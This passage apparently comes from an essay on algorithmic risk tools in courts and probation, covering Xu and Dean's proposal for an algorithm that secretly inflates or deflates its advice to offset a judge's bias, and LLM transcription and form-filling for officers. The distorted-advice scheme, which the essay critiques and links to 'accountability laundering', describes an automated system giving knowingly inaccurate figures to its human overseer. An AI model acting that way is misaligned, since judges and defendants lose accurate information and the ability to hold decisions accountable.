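Suppose a loan applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1. If the algorithm reported those odds, a manager with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5 would treat them as 2 to 1, or 67%. The algorithm therefore reports odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, which the manager treats as 80%. In another example, the ideal decision is 0.4 for both a man and a woman, but the judge is more lenient with women, so the algorithm recommends 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman.

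If this worked, it would counteract selective overrides without anyone having to persuade the judge to change. Xu and Dean show that under fairly general conditions an algorithm could learn the judge's rule from past decisions, even if it had never distorted its advice before. But they assume that the algorithm is given the ideal decision and has all the information the judge has. Neither assumption holds in a pretrial hearing, where the judge may hear about a weapon or a mental health crisis that isn't in the algorithm's data.

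The proposal to have the algorithm offset judges' bias is more dangerous when answers may be altered. If a judge notices that officers record group B's answers too harshly, the judge may compensate by releasing group B's members more often than their scores suggest. The algorithm would treat this as favouritism and give harsher advice about group B, which would cancel the judge's correction.

The method also fails if the judge learns how the algorithm distorts its advice, because the judge can then work out the undistorted figure and apply the old bias to that. If the algorithm distorts its advice further, the judge can adjust again, and in Xu and Dean's model, repeated rounds eventually leave the advice almost uninformative. When each side accounts for the other's adjustments, the algorithm can only give a rough range, which gets wider the more they disagree. In the extreme case, it gives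 the same advice about everyone.

Xu and Dean also warn of "accountability laundering", in which the designers would secretly steer the decision while the judge took the blame for it. A defendant who asked to see his score would get a number chosen to influence the judge, not an estimate of his risk. A court that knows a judge is biased would do better to tell the judge about the bias than to alter the score.

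### Transcription and automatic form-filling

Language models could do some of the officer's writing. Probation officers in England and Wales already have Justice Transcribe, an AI transcription tool.

Transcription removes the officer's influence over how the conversation is written down, but not over the conversation itself. If an officer asks a leading question, an accurate transcript may contain a misleading answer, but it will also contain the question, so a reviewer can see what went wrong. The reviewer can also see which questions the officer skipped.

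Having a model fill in the form goes further, and its value depends on the text the model is given. When the officer recorded "no" for strangulation although the victim had described it, a model working from the full transcript could have entered "yes". If it had worked from the officer's notes instead, it might have repeated the "no", and the officer's influence would then be harder to see because the answer would seem to come from the software.

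A model can also apply one definition of "history of drug abuse" to every interview. That would reduce the differences between officers, but a lower intraclass correlation would not show that the answers had become more accurate. If the model too readily classifies one group's way of speaking about drugs as evidence of abuse, every officer's forms will contain the same bias, and comparing officers won't detect it. An agency should therefore have people score a sample of recordings without seeing the model's answers, then compare across groups how often the model recorded a history of abuse when the people did not, and how often the reverse happened.

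The officer would presumably still check the draft because models make mistakes, but checking gives the officer another chance to alter answers, and a hurried officer may approve a wrong draft without reading it. If the system keeps the recording, the draft and the officer's changes, an auditor can trace each answer to its origin, whereas keeping only the approved form makes the officer's changes look like the model's work. However, some victims and defendants will say less if they know that a recording exists and who might hear it.

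More modestly, a model could compare the completed form with the other documents in the case and flag contradictions for a supervisor. In the Fields case, the officer had a witness statement that pointed to a higher risk than his form did, and nobody compared the two. A model could have done that before the officer left the police station, without choosing the answers or the risk level.
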